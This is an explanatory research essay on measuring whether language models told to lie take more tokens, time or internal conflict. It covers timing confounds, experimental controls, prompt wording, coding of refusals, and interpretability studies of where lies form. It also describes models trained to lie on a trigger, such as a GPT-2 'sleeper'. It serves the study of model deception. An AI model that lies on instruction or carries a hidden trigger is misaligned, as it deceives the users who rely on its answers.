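Speculative decoding neither speeds up nor delays the first token. When the large model rejects a draft of "Paris", the software samples "Lyon" or another city in the same cycle, and only the tokens after it have to wait for another run. Speculative decoding can therefore affect how long a model takes to finish a long answer or hidden reasoning, but it does not make a one-word lie arrive later than a one-word truth.

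The speed-up also varies with hardware. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey of these methods, finds that most help more on high-performance graphics processors. An experimenter who runs the model can turn speculative decoding off, or log how many drafted tokens the large model keeps in each condition, but a user of a commercial service may not know whether speculative decoding is on.

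### Controls on a local machine

A timing experiment on a local machine should use the same hardware, software version and model file throughout, because an update partway through could change the decoding speed for every later request. It should also run one request at a time (a batch size of one). A server that groups requests produces each token more slowly as the group grows. With continuous batching, where requests join and leave the group as others finish, the speed can change in the middle of a reply.

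Batching can also exaggerate the effect of length on response time. Suppose an experimenter sends all the lie prompts in one batch and then all the truth prompts in another. If the lies are longer, they keep slowing one another down, while the truthful replies finish sooner and free capacity for those still running. The lies then take longer both because they have more tokens and because each token takes more time.

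The first request after starting the software may include the time needed to load the model. The *Usage* page for Ollama, a program for running models locally, lists separate times for loading the model, processing the prompt (prefill) and generating the output (decoding), all in nanoseconds, along with token counts for the prompt and the output. An experimenter can use these measurements to discard the loading time and to tell whether a delay came from prefill or decoding. A simpler way to keep loading time out of the results is to send a few warm-up requests before measuring.

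Prompt caching is another source of bias. Many servers store the intermediate results of prefill and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. At 5,000 tokens a second, prefill of a 200-token prompt takes 40 milliseconds, and a full cache match would save nearly all of that. If the truthful prompts often match the cache and the lie prompts don't, the gap would be 20 times as large as the effect of 10 extra prompt tokens. The safest solution is to turn caching off. If that isn't possible, the experimenter should give both conditions an equal chance of a match, for example by placing the question before the instruction so that both prompts begin the same way. Some systems also have a semantic cache, which can match prompts that are similar in meaning but not identical. The experimenter has to disable this too, because a stored reply involves no decoding and its timing is unrelated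 to how the model would have answered.

Random order protects against changes that the experimenter can't prevent, such as a processor slowing down as it heats up. Morales and colleagues randomised the order of the three conditions because of network instability and hardware load. Interleaving the conditions matters more than the number of repetitions. If every lie were timed in the morning and every truth in the evening, even a thousand repetitions of each couldn't separate the effect of lying from the effect of the time of day.

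Two further checks take little effort. The first is to send the identical prompt many times at temperature zero, randomly assign the replies to two imaginary conditions, and compare their times. A large gap between the conditions suggests that the set-up produces differences by itself. The standard deviation of the times can also be used in the sample-size formula. The second check is to stop every reply after the same number of tokens, say 200, and compare how long lies and truths take to reach that point. With caching and speculative decoding off and prompts of equal length, they should take the same time. If they don't, the set-up still has an uncontrolled source of delay.

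### What a commercial service adds

A company may use the content of a prompt to decide which model handles it or how much reasoning to allow. Its router might classify an instruction to play a liar as complicated and send it to a slower model, while sending the plain question to a fast one. The experimenter would then be comparing two models. Fixing the model name and reasoning setting reduces this risk but does not always eliminate it, because the same name can refer to different versions over time.

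Safety filters can add time too. A separate classifier may screen the prompt before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. If requests to deceive trigger an extra check more often than ordinary requests, lies will arrive later even if the model takes no longer to produce them. A check of 150 milliseconds on one lie prompt in ten would raise the average by 15 milliseconds, more than seven times the delay from 10 extra prompt tokens. If a filter holds back the whole reply until it has finished checking, the time to first visible token also includes all the decoding.

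Some services return information that helps to separate these delays. Groq reports the queue time, the service tier and a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration that handled the request. An experimenter can subtract the queue time and limit comparisons to replies with the same fingerprint and tier. Users can also estimate the network delay with a ping, a small message that the server returns at once. Zhang and colleagues subtracted ping times when they used a machine in Ohio to measure open models running on a rented server in Oregon. But a ping measures the network at one moment and leaves out the time spent in the queue, in any filter and in setting up the request.

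Times from different services are not comparable even after these corrections. Groq's sample record shows a decoding speed of 1,200 tokens a second. At that speed, the same 300 extra reasoning tokens from the worked example would take a quarter of a second instead of 3 seconds. Papers that report extra time in seconds should therefore also give the token counts, or at least the decoding speed.

### Why people read a delay as thought

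People may draw conclusions from a delay without any of these controls. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this in an experiment at New York University with 240 adults in the United States. Participants used GPT-4o for three short tasks, either creating something, such as a slogan, or getting advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend. The software held back every reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, depending on the group, then displayed it at a constant 25 tokens a second. The delay was artificial, so it contained no information about how the model had produced the answer.

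Participants in the slower groups nonetheless judged the replies more thoughtful. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Both slower groups differed significantly from the fastest (p = 0.008 and p = 0.040). Only the 9-second group rated the replies significantly more useful than the 2-second group did, at 6.44 compared with 6.19. These are small differences between high ratings, and the delay had no significant effect on how clear, relevant or trustworthy people found the replies.

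Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the system was thinking or processing, 63 said it made little or no difference to them, and some suspected a technical fault. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, NYU Tandon's account of the study, warns that people may trust slow systems too much. The study's trust ratings don't support this, although a questionnaire after low-stakes tasks might miss such an effect.

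The experiment also shows how hard it is to control response time through a commercial service. Tan and colleagues built their software to fix the delay, but they had to exclude 63 of 309 participants because the typical delay exceeded the intended one by more than 20 percent. The results show that people can attribute deliberation to a model when the delay comes entirely from the software around it. They don't show that people take a slow answer for a false one, because the participants were not trying to spot lies. But a user who has heard that models take longer to lie could make a similar mistake about an answer that was delayed in a queue.

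## How can the cost of falsehood be separated from the cost of the instruction?

An experimenter can separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of the instruction by asking the same questions under other instructions that each keep some features of the instruction to lie and drop others. If a model writes as much when it truthfully points out a wrong option as when it lies, the extra length doesn't come from falsehood. The 2026 token experiment by Morales and colleagues had one control of this kind, the truth-indifferent role, but it didn't make the models indifferent to the truth. A fuller experiment needs an open-weight reasoning model, a few hundred questions and perhaps a day of computing.

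### Choosing the questions

The experimenter first finds questions that the model can answer by asking each one 10 or 20 times with a neutral prompt, which assigns no role and doesn't mention truth. Each trial is a new conversation with the options in a new order, and the experimenter keeps only the questions that the model gets right every time.

A model that guesses among four options has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all of ten trials. With two options, it takes 20 trials to make the chance that small. Unreliable knowledge is harder to screen out. A model that gets a question right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of passing ten trials and a 12 percent chance of passing 20.

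The new conversations matter because earlier text can greatly shorten reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave GPT-OSS-120B a set of hard science questions. The model wrote an average of 10,762 reasoning tokens when a question came first in a conversation, and 4,476 when an unrelated problem came before it.

Screening out questions a model can't answer also changes its measured compliance rate. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. On school science questions, the smallest model still picked the right option 56 percent of the time, so it seemed to comply almost half the time, but it often didn't know the answer. On the questions it had answered correctly under an ordinary instruction, it failed to comply 80 percent of the time.

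The truth condition needs fresh runs because the screening trials were selected for being correct, and correct runs may be shorter than usual. Keeping the neutral prompt as a separate condition would also help, because the truth condition in the 2026 experiment was a role too, and a model playing a truth-teller might write less than it normally does. Part of the gap would then come from unusually short true answers rather than the length of the false ones.

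Questions about plain facts are the safest. For questions about what someone ought to do, Morales and colleagues recommend recording how the model answers before assigning it any role, and the screening trials provide that record.

### What each control removes

The table uses the question "What is the capital of France?" with the options A (Paris), B (Lyon), C (Marseille) and D (London).

| Condition | Instruction | Expected answer | What it removes from the lie condition |
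|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Play someone who always says what is true | A | Everything except the role-play |
| Lie | Play someone who always says what is false | B, C or D | Nothing |
| Wrong option, named truthfully | Play someone who always points out an incorrect option | B, C or D | The false claim |
| Dictated answer | Answer with the letter B | B | The search for an answer |
| Two options | Lie, with only Paris and Lyon on offer | Lyon | The choice among lies |
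| Fictional setting | A story in which Lyon is the capital, then the question | B | The conflict with what the prompt says is true |
| Truth-indifferent role | Play someone who doesn't care what is true | Any letter | The need to avoid the truth |
| Unusual truthful role | Play a ghost under oath, who always says what is true | A | The false answer, but not the odd role |

In the most informative control, the model truthfully names a wrong option. This takes nearly all the same steps as lying. The model finds the right answer, avoids it, chooses one of the others and gives the same letter as it would in a lie. Suppose a model averages 100 reasoning tokens in the truth condition, 204 in the lie condition and 190 when it truthfully names a wrong option. Lying adds 104 tokens, but 90 of them also appear without any false claim, so only 14 are specific to asserting a falsehood.

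The two instructions have to make clear what the letter means, since the reply "B" looks the same under both. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's wordings was "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question." A model could take this as a request to claim that Lyon is the capital or to report that it isn't. If the instruction to lie assigns the model a role, the control should assign one too. Otherwise, some of the 14 tokens could come from playing a role.

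Dictating the answer removes the need to search for a false one. In the best version, software picks a letter at random for each four-option question and tells the model to give it. The letter is right a quarter of the time, so the same instruction produces both true and false answers and is equally odd in either case. If false letters still come with longer reasoning, the oddness of the instruction can't be the reason. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have repeated the letter without checking whether it was true.

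Models don't always do what a prompt tells them to. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models explicitly told to follow false information used it in their reasoning only 37.75 percent of the time, about as often as without the instruction. Models are probably more likely to comply when told to give a single letter than when told to accept a false premise, but the experimenter has to check that they comply.

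A question with two options has only one false answer, so a model told to lie doesn't have to choose among falsehoods. Removing options may also shorten truthful reasoning, so the comparison should use the ratio of lie length to truth length in each version. If the four-option version takes 100 tokens for truths and 204 for lies, and the two-option version takes 80 and 130, the ratios are 2.04 and 1.63. The larger number of options then accounts for a factor of about 1.26. One prompt from Campbell and colleagues suggests a further control for true-or-false questions. It told LLaMA-2 to output "True" if a statement was false and "False" if it was true. They counted this as a lying prompt, but it could equally define a code in which the reversed word is the correct output.

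A fictional setting can make the same unfamiliar answer true within the prompt. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) wrote two kinds of prompt that produce the same false statements, for use as training data. One told the model that it answers questions about a topic incorrectly, based on a stated false claim, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. The other described a world where the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true. They did not measure length, but their prompts would suit an experiment that did. If answers from inside the story take as many tokens as lies, the extra length comes from departing from a familiar fact and not from saying something false. Since the story supplies the answer, the fair comparison is with a lie that the prompt also supplies, rather than one the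 model has to come up with.

Before using the truth-indifferent role again, experimenters should remove the request to think carefully from every condition, because it contradicted the role. They should then check that the share of correct answers is near 25 percent. If it isn't, dictating a random letter is a more reliable way to get answers chosen without regard to truth. An experimenter with limited time could leave this role out.

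An unusual truthful role, such as a ghost under oath, tests whether oddness alone lengthens the reasoning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) notes that requests for wrong answers are rare in the data developers use to train models to follow instructions, and such a role is presumably rare there too. The experiment should use several roles, because Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found that the benefit of role-play prompts depends heavily on the model, the subject and the language of the prompt. They studied the quality of answers, but length could vary as much.

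A model playing a ghost under oath also has less to do than a model told to lie, because it can give the right answer as soon as it finds it. Farajidizaji and Raina added a step without adding a falsehood by using an instruction to solve an arithmetic problem and return twice the answer. The multiple-choice equivalent is to give the letter after the correct one, with A following D. The model then has to find the correct answer and write something else, but it doesn't have to choose a lie and makes no false claim.

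These effects can't be added up, because the controls overlap. Suppose that, in the invented example, the answer under the ghost instruction takes 150 tokens. Of the 90 extra tokens for naming a wrong option, 50 might then come from the instruction's oddness and 40 from finding another option. That division holds only if the two instructions are equally odd and the steps don't affect each other, and both are hard to establish.

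### How much does the wording matter?

Morales and colleagues used one sentence for each condition. Their repeated passes show that those sentences reliably produce a difference, but not that other sentences would. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws the same distinction for model evaluations in general, where rerunning a prompt tests whether a result is repeatable and rewording it tests whether the measurement is robust.

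The wording of a request for a wrong answer can strongly affect whether a model complies. Farajidizaji and Raina wrote three versions of each instruction. On the school science questions, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 91.7 percent of the time under the ordinary instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between wordings. When asked for a wrong option, the model failed to comply on 36 percent of the questions it could answer, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The 27-billion-parameter model failed on only 0.5 percent, with little difference between wordings. Wording mattered most in the models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which had only partly learned to comply.

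Morales and colleagues also used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it lied 97.5 percent of the time. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off its reasoning, which may explain its higher rate of failing to lie in their tests, 20 percent on the science questions.

Studies of other tasks also find that prompt wording has large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and an evaluation of 20 models in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the template around a question influences a model's raw output scores more than the question does. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the 20 most relevant genes from a table. Some models gave almost the same list for two similar wordings. Others gave lists with very little in common, even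 when each wording produced stable results on repeated runs.

The effect isn't always so large. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used models to imitate participants in psychology experiments. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the score by at most 13.3 points, less than switching between four designs for the simulated participant did. All these studies measured which answer a model gave. How much a paraphrase changes the length of the model's reasoning is largely unknown, so an experiment on lying would have to measure it.

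Paraphrases work best in matched sets, with one wording for each condition, that differ only in the words that define the condition. Pacchiardi and colleagues did something similar with 17 instructions to lie and an analogous group of instructions to be honest. None of the wordings should prescribe how to reason. Farajidizaji and Raina, in one wording, told the model to determine the correct option carefully and then select a different one. That extra step would lengthen the reasoning by itself.

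The wordings in a set should also have the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, because extra text in a prompt tends to shorten reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues put passages of Shakespeare before mathematics problems, and a few hundred tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent. Most of the reduction came after the model had first reached an answer, when it would normally have double-checked. If a long instruction to lie had the same effect, and lying itself made reasoning 11.5 percent longer, the measured result would be a 9 percent decrease (1.115 × 0.82 = 0.91). A difference of a few words probably matters much less, but a story of several paragraphs needs a true counterpart of equal length.

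Villegas-Suarez and colleagues put the same style rules in their true and false prompts, and for each false story they wrote a true one in the same form. But their prompts for wrong trivia answers also contained a long passage on how to construct a mistake. This passage is harmless for producing training data, but it would spoil a comparison of reasoning length.

The analysis then has to treat the wordings as a sample. Psychologists have known since 1973 that an experiment with a few particular words can't support a claim about language in general unless its statistics allow for variation between words. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes this error, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and recommends mixed-effects regression as the remedy for language models too. An instruction to lie is one of many possible instructions in the same way that a word is one of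 many. For the average difference in log tokens between two conditions, the standard error is approximately

√(s²/n + w²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across n questions, and w its standard deviation across m sets of wordings. Suppose s is 0.5, w is 0.2 and there are 165 questions. With one set of wordings, the standard error is 0.20. An analysis that ignored wording would report 0.04. Eight sets would bring the true figure down to 0.08.

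GPT-OSS's ratio of 2.04 in the 2026 experiment is a difference of 0.71 in log tokens, which wording variation of 0.2 would be unlikely to produce. Gemma's ratio of 1.11 is a difference of only 0.11, which one unusual sentence could easily produce. The 0.2 is an invented value, and a single wording per condition is not enough to estimate the real one.

Each wording also needs a fair number of runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single reply per prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with the randomness of sampling. Reporting the results separately for each set is a simple check. With six sets, the probability that the lie would by chance be longer in all of them, or shorter in all of them, is about 3 percent. With five sets it is 6 percent, so six is a sensible minimum.

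### Refusals, hedges and accidental truths

Some replies in the lie condition will not be plain lies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort trivia replies into four categories: refusals, correct answers, wrong answers with any hint that they were wrong, and confident wrong answers. A study of length should separate hedges from open disclosures, because a disclosure can add a whole sentence.

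| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | "Lyon." |
| Hedged falsehood | "It may be Lyon." |
| Disclosed lie | "Lyon. Please note that this answer is deliberately false." |
| Truthful answer | "Paris." |
| Refusal | "I'd prefer not to give a false answer." |
| Unusable | An empty reply, or two answers |

A model told to lie can still give a truthful answer by accident. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), models told to play someone weak at mathematics often made a mistake, then corrected it and gave the right answer. A response in the lie condition could similarly be long because the model lied and then corrected itself, and excluding that response would hide the correction.

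Software can't assign all these codes. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted most answers as correct if they contained the reference answer, and checked this method by hand on several hundred questions. That method would count "Lyon, though the real answer is Paris" as correct. Two people should therefore code the replies independently, without seeing the instruction or the token count. A disclosed lie will still reveal its condition, but a coder who doesn't know the length can't be influenced by it. The judge in the trivia study, by contrast, knew that the model had been asked for wrong answers. A length experiment should use the same coding rules for every condition.

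Agreement between coders needs a correction for chance. Suppose each coder labels 90 percent of the replies as plain falsehoods and the rest as something else. They would agree 82 percent of the time even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

so an observed agreement of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.72. With thousands of replies, two people could code a random sample of several hundred and a language model the rest, provided that its codes agree with theirs on the sample.

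The visible reply needs two token counts, one with disclaimers and one without. Reasoning is harder to divide. A model may use 50 tokens considering whether it is allowed to lie, and removing those sentences from the count doesn't remove their influence on what follows. Annotators can still label each sentence as finding the truth, interpreting the role, choosing an answer, asking whether lying is allowed, or checking. Morales and colleagues proposed a systematic analysis of this kind for future work.

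An experimenter could also forbid disclaimers, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did when they banned hedges, notes and the word "mistake". Such a ban may itself give the model something to reason about, so the truth condition should include it too.

### Why compliant answers alone can mislead

Morales and colleagues excluded truthful answers from the lie condition and lost few runs, but the same rule could cause serious problems with a less compliant model. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it would remove more than a third of the runs on the science questions, and the share would differ with each wording.

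Suppose a model averages 100 tokens in the truth condition, where it always complies. In the lie condition, it lies in 60 of 100 runs, using 100 tokens in each. In the other 40, it deliberates for 300 tokens, then lies in half and tells the truth in the rest. The average is 180 tokens over all 100 runs but 150 over the 80 that ended in a lie. Analysing only the compliant runs lowers the apparent increase over the truth condition from 80 tokens to 50, because it excludes the 20 long runs that ended in a true answer.

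The bias can also go the other way. If the 20 non-compliant runs were refusals of 30 tokens each, the average over all runs would be 126. The compliant runs would still average 150, so the cost would appear to be 50 tokens instead of 26.

An experiment on lying can analyse every usable run under the instruction that produced it, whether or not the model complied, just as medical trials often keep patients who stop taking a drug in their assigned group. This measures the cost of an instruction to lie, while the compliant runs alone give a possibly biased measure of the cost of lying. Reports should give both results and the share of runs with each code in each condition. If the two results differ much, selection may explain part of the apparent cost.

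### The analysis and the number of questions

For each question, the experimenter averages the logarithm of the token count over all runs in each condition, then subtracts one condition's average from the other's. Averaging these differences across questions and converting back from logarithms gives the ratio of token counts between the conditions. In the invented example, the ratio is 2.04 for the lie compared with the truth, and 1.074 for the lie compared with truthfully naming a wrong option.

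The full analysis is the mixed-effects regression that Morales and colleagues used, with an added term for the wording set. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives code for a similar regression and advises simplifying it only if the calculation fails. For chat models that sometimes answer without reasoning, as Gemma did, the analysis also needs the separate regression for whether any reasoning occurs.

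The number of questions needed is approximately

n = 7.84 s²/d²

where d is the logarithm of the ratio to detect and s is again the standard deviation of the paired differences. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with the same two values as in the formula for response times. With s = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Ratio | d | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.04 (lie and truth, GPT-OSS) | 0.713 | 4 |
| 1.115 (lie and truth, Gemma) | 0.109 | 165 |
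| 1.074 (lie and wrong option named truthfully, invented) | 0.071 | 388 |

Four questions are too few for the approximation, because the value 1.96 assumes a large sample. With four questions, the correct threshold is 3.18. Four differences also give a poor estimate of s, and four questions can't represent a whole subject. Thirty would be a reasonable minimum even for an effect this large. The last row matters more, because an experiment of 30 questions could easily detect that lying doubles the length of the reasoning but would have little chance of detecting the 14 tokens specific to falsehood. All these figures assume that the experiment uses enough wordings to keep the wording term in the standard error small.

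More runs per question also help, up to a point. With r runs per condition,

s² = t² + 2v²/r

where t is the standard deviation of the true effect across questions and v that of log tokens between runs of the same question. If t is 0.3 and v is 0.4, detecting a ratio of 1.074 takes about 636 questions with one run per condition and 202 with eight. Even unlimited runs would not bring it below 140, because the effect itself differs between questions. A pilot study on 30 other questions can supply rough values for t and v.

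Such an experiment would take about eight hours at 100 tokens a second. Four hundred questions in six conditions, with one run for each of eight wordings, make 19,200 replies of about 150 tokens each. The conditions should run in random order on one version of the model, and each answer option should appear equally often under each letter.

### What to decide beforehand, and what would count against a cost

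With this many conditions, wordings and ways to exclude replies, an experimenter who decides afterwards can nearly always find some significant difference. The following should therefore be in a dated public document before the main runs begin:

- the questions and the rule for screening them
- the exact wording of every instruction
- the model version, its settings and the number of runs
- the coding rules and the treatment of each code
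- the main comparison, which should be between lying and truthfully naming a wrong option
- the smallest ratio that would matter

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that falsehood has no cost, because a small experiment will often miss a real one. The evidence for that has to exclude any cost large enough to matter. If the smallest ratio of interest is 1.05, the whole 95 percent confidence interval should lie between about 0.95 and 1.05. An estimate of 1.01 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.04 would meet this standard. With s = 0.5 and no real difference, an experiment needs about 1,100 questions for an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard. With the eight runs per condition in the earlier example, it needs about 570.

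Such a result would count against the claim that asserting a falsehood itself takes extra tokens, even if lies took twice as many tokens as truths. If an unusual truthful role lengthened the reasoning as much as lying did, the oddness of the instruction could explain the whole gap between lies and truths. If the lie were longer under some wordings and shorter under others, the difference would reflect those wordings rather than lying in general. If lies took no more tokens than truths under any wording, with a narrow interval around a ratio of 1, there would be no extra length to explain.

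The invented example could easily be inconclusive. A ratio of 1.074 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.16 is compatible with falsehood adding nothing and with it adding 16 percent, and the experimenter would need more questions or more wordings to tell which is right.

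## Would a measured cost show internal conflict?

Extra tokens, time or surprisal in false answers would not by themselves show internal conflict. They could come from a truthful answer competing with the false one, but also from a task with more steps. Studies of the network's internal activity give better evidence. In one of them, a model predicted the true answer before it predicted the false one. This happened while the model was processing the prompt, so a count of output tokens would have missed it.

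### What "conflict" can mean

Researchers who write about conflict in a lying model may be making any of four claims, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The true and false answers compete for output | The probability of each answer, and how often the model tells the truth when told to lie |
| The written reasoning mentions a clash with honesty | The share of reasoning traces that contain such a passage |
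| The network represents the truth while producing the falsehood | Probes of internal activity, and experiments that alter it |
| The model undergoes something like reluctance | No accepted measurement |

Some competition for output is almost inevitable, since a model told to lie about the capital of France will still give "Paris" some probability. A probability of 0.05 for "Paris" and 0.40 for "Lyon" suggests weak competition, while 0.45 and 0.50 would suggest strong competition. Neither case requires extra tokens, because the model can produce "Lyon" in a single step. A long trace may involve no competition with the truth, for example if the model has ruled out Paris and is comparing Lyon with Marseille.

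A conflict mentioned in a model's reasoning is easy to find, but its effect on the answer is hard to judge. Qwen's remark that the liar role might be a safety test does not show that this possibility changed the answer or accounts for most of the extra length. Some published measures of "internal conflict" are also based on text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the term for evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Another Claude model scored this from about 2,400 test conversations, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor. The score describes what the model wrote, so it would miss any conflict that did not appear in the text.

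Stored knowledge alone does not show that a network represents the truth while it lies. A model that answers "Paris" in the truth condition has the fact in its parameters, but that fact may play no part when the model says "Lyon". A probe can show that the true answer is recoverable from the network's activity during a lie, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether it does requires changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes, as Campbell and colleagues did when they copied activity from honest runs into lying ones.

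### The case for conflict and the case against it

Training gives chat models a strong habit of answering truthfully, and an instruction to lie has to override it. This would explain why models write about whether they may lie, why some add disclaimers or refuse, and why Yuan and colleagues found deceptive choices easier to change than honest ones. It also resembles the leading account of why people take longer to lie than to tell the truth.

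Extra tokens in false answers need not show internal conflict, because rejecting the right option and choosing another would take tokens even in a system with no preference for honesty. GPT-OSS also reasoned at length in the truth-indifferent condition, where its answers were mostly correct. This weakens the conflict account because the model had no need to override the truth when it answered correctly, although the odd role may still have clashed with its training.

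The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | If overriding honesty causes the cost | If extra steps cause the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model before honesty training | Little or no cost | About the same cost as after training |
| A model trained to lie | No cost, or a cost for telling the truth | The same cost if it still finds the truth first, and none if it has learned the false answers directly |
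| Truthfully naming a wrong option | About as long as a truthful answer | About as long as a lie |

A model trained to lie provides limited evidence about internal conflict. If it showed no cost, that could mean training had removed its habit of honesty or taught it a shortcut to the false answer. An experimenter would have to use questions outside its training data and check that it could still answer them correctly. In most cases, the trigger-trained models that Asad and colleagues tested still wrote less probable text when they answered falsely, so training to lie doesn't always remove every difference. But those models also kept answering correctly without the trigger, so they had both the habit of honesty and the habit of lying.

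Testing a model before honesty training is difficult too. After only its first stage of training, a model follows instructions poorly and already favours many true answers because they are common in its training text. It would be better to compare two versions of a model with the same instruction training, only one of which had also learned to be honest. Developers have versions close to what this comparison needs. For example, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, which lacked its safeguards and harmlessness training, but these may still have learned to be honest.

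The most informative experiment would combine this comparison with the control that truthfully names a wrong option. If L is the average number of tokens in a lie and W the average when the model truthfully names a wrong option, the effect of honesty training is

ln(L/W) after training − ln(L/W) before training

Suppose, in an invented example, that L is 204 and W is 190 after honesty training, compared with 180 and 178 before it. The result is 0.071 − 0.011 = 0.060, so honesty training makes lies about 6 percent longer relative to the control. That increase alone would not show why lies became longer. The model might be overriding a habit, or it might have learned to double-check its answer whenever it is about to say something false.

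### When habit competes with an instruction

The Stroop task, a standard psychology test, puts a habit in competition with an instruction without asking participants to say anything false. They see colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in green, and have to name the ink's colour. Their habit is to read the word, and they generally take longer to answer when the word names a different colour.

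In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave this task to language models and found that they failed as the lists grew longer. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, accuracy fell to 0 percent on lists of 40 words when some words matched their ink and others didn't. The models were completely correct only when strings of X's replaced the words. Evidently they could identify the colours, and the readable words caused the errors.

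The published abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, attributes this to the lack of an explicit mechanism for executive control, the ability to resolve such conflicts and select what is relevant. De Langis et al. (2026) similarly found that models exceeded normal human scores on most tests of working memory but seemed to have difficulty inhibiting automatic responses. Models that reason in writing often did not fully make up for this difficulty. The Stroop failure rates may not apply to current models, because the main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old (TechRadar, *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*).

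Competition mainly delays people's answers, but in these models it appeared as errors, because a model that answers without written reasoning can't take longer over a difficult word. In an experiment on instructed falsehood, the corresponding error is a truthful answer in the lie condition. Morales and colleagues found few of these, but they asked one question at a time and requested only a one-letter answer. A closer parallel to the Stroop test would ask the model to answer 40 questions falsely in a single reply. If the model gave the true answer by mistake more often towards the end of the list, and this happened less when it was truthfully naming wrong options, that would be good evidence of competition, regardless of the token counts.

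Written reasoning may give a model a way to resolve such competition. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 such models on 4,410 tasks based on Stroop and similar tests, and report that additional computation helps resolve conflicts. This supports a link between conflict and cost, but not one specific to lying. The right answer in a Stroop test is a true statement about the ink's color, so a model can need extra computation to overcome a habit even when it answers truthfully.

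### Where in the network a lie forms

Huan and colleagues looked for the origin of lies inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They define the probability of truth as the combined probability of all correct answers, averaged over the questions:

P(truth | instruction) = average over questions of Σ P(correct answer | question, instruction)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | instruction to lie)

The sum covers every answer on a list of correct ones. The same subtraction without an instruction to lie gives the probability of an ordinary mistake, or hallucination. Adding up the correct answers allows for different wordings, but the definition counts everything else as a lie. A model that says "Paris" half the time and refuses the other half would have a lying probability of 0.5 without saying anything false. Some experiments altered the network and produced refusals or nonsense, so for those Huan and colleagues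 had a language model rate how deceptive each reply was on a ten-point scale.

To see how the answer develops, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activity into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last. In their main example, they prompted the model to lie in one word about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with little uncertainty. Two tokens later, among the formatting markers that separate the question from the reply, the predictions were spread over several lies, including "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". The model then answered "Melbourne".

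The researchers tested whether these markers mattered by switching off parts of the network at those positions in 200 prompts. Feed-forward blocks are the parts of each layer that process every token separately. When the researchers switched them off anywhere in roughly the first 15 layers, the model lied much less well and often told the truth instead. The same change had little effect when the prompt asked for a truthful answer. They also traced how information moves by blocking attention between tokens. Information about the subject of the question ("Australia") reaches the markers around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13.

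Only a small part of the network seems essential to this process. Llama has 1,024 attention units, called heads, and removing 12 of them reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a similar structure in later layers, from 13 to 23.

These results support the claim that the network represents the truth, at least just before it forms the lie. They are also consistent with a truthful default, since damaging the parts involved in lying restored truthful answers. But blocking attention to the word "lie" is much like deleting the instruction, and without that instruction the model would be expected to answer truthfully. The experiments compared lying only with plain truthful answering, so the same heads might carry out any instruction that changes the usual answer, such as one to truthfully name a wrong option.

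All of this happens during prefill, before the model has written anything. The formatting markers are also present in the truth condition, so forming a lie at those markers adds no output tokens. A model can represent the truth and select among falsehoods to produce a one-word lie without making its answer longer.

### Does lying leave a signature in the activity?

In *Rift*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Nyoma proposes a direct measure of conflict in a model's activity. Nyoma asks whether a model that lies about something it knows differs internally from one that is simply wrong.

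For the main test, Nyoma trained two kinds of liar from GPT-2, an early language model without chat training. The "sleeper" learned to answer correctly normally, but incorrectly when a trigger came before the question. The "naive liar" learned only wrong answers. Both gave the same wrong answers in the test, so the answers being wrong could not by itself explain a difference between the two models.

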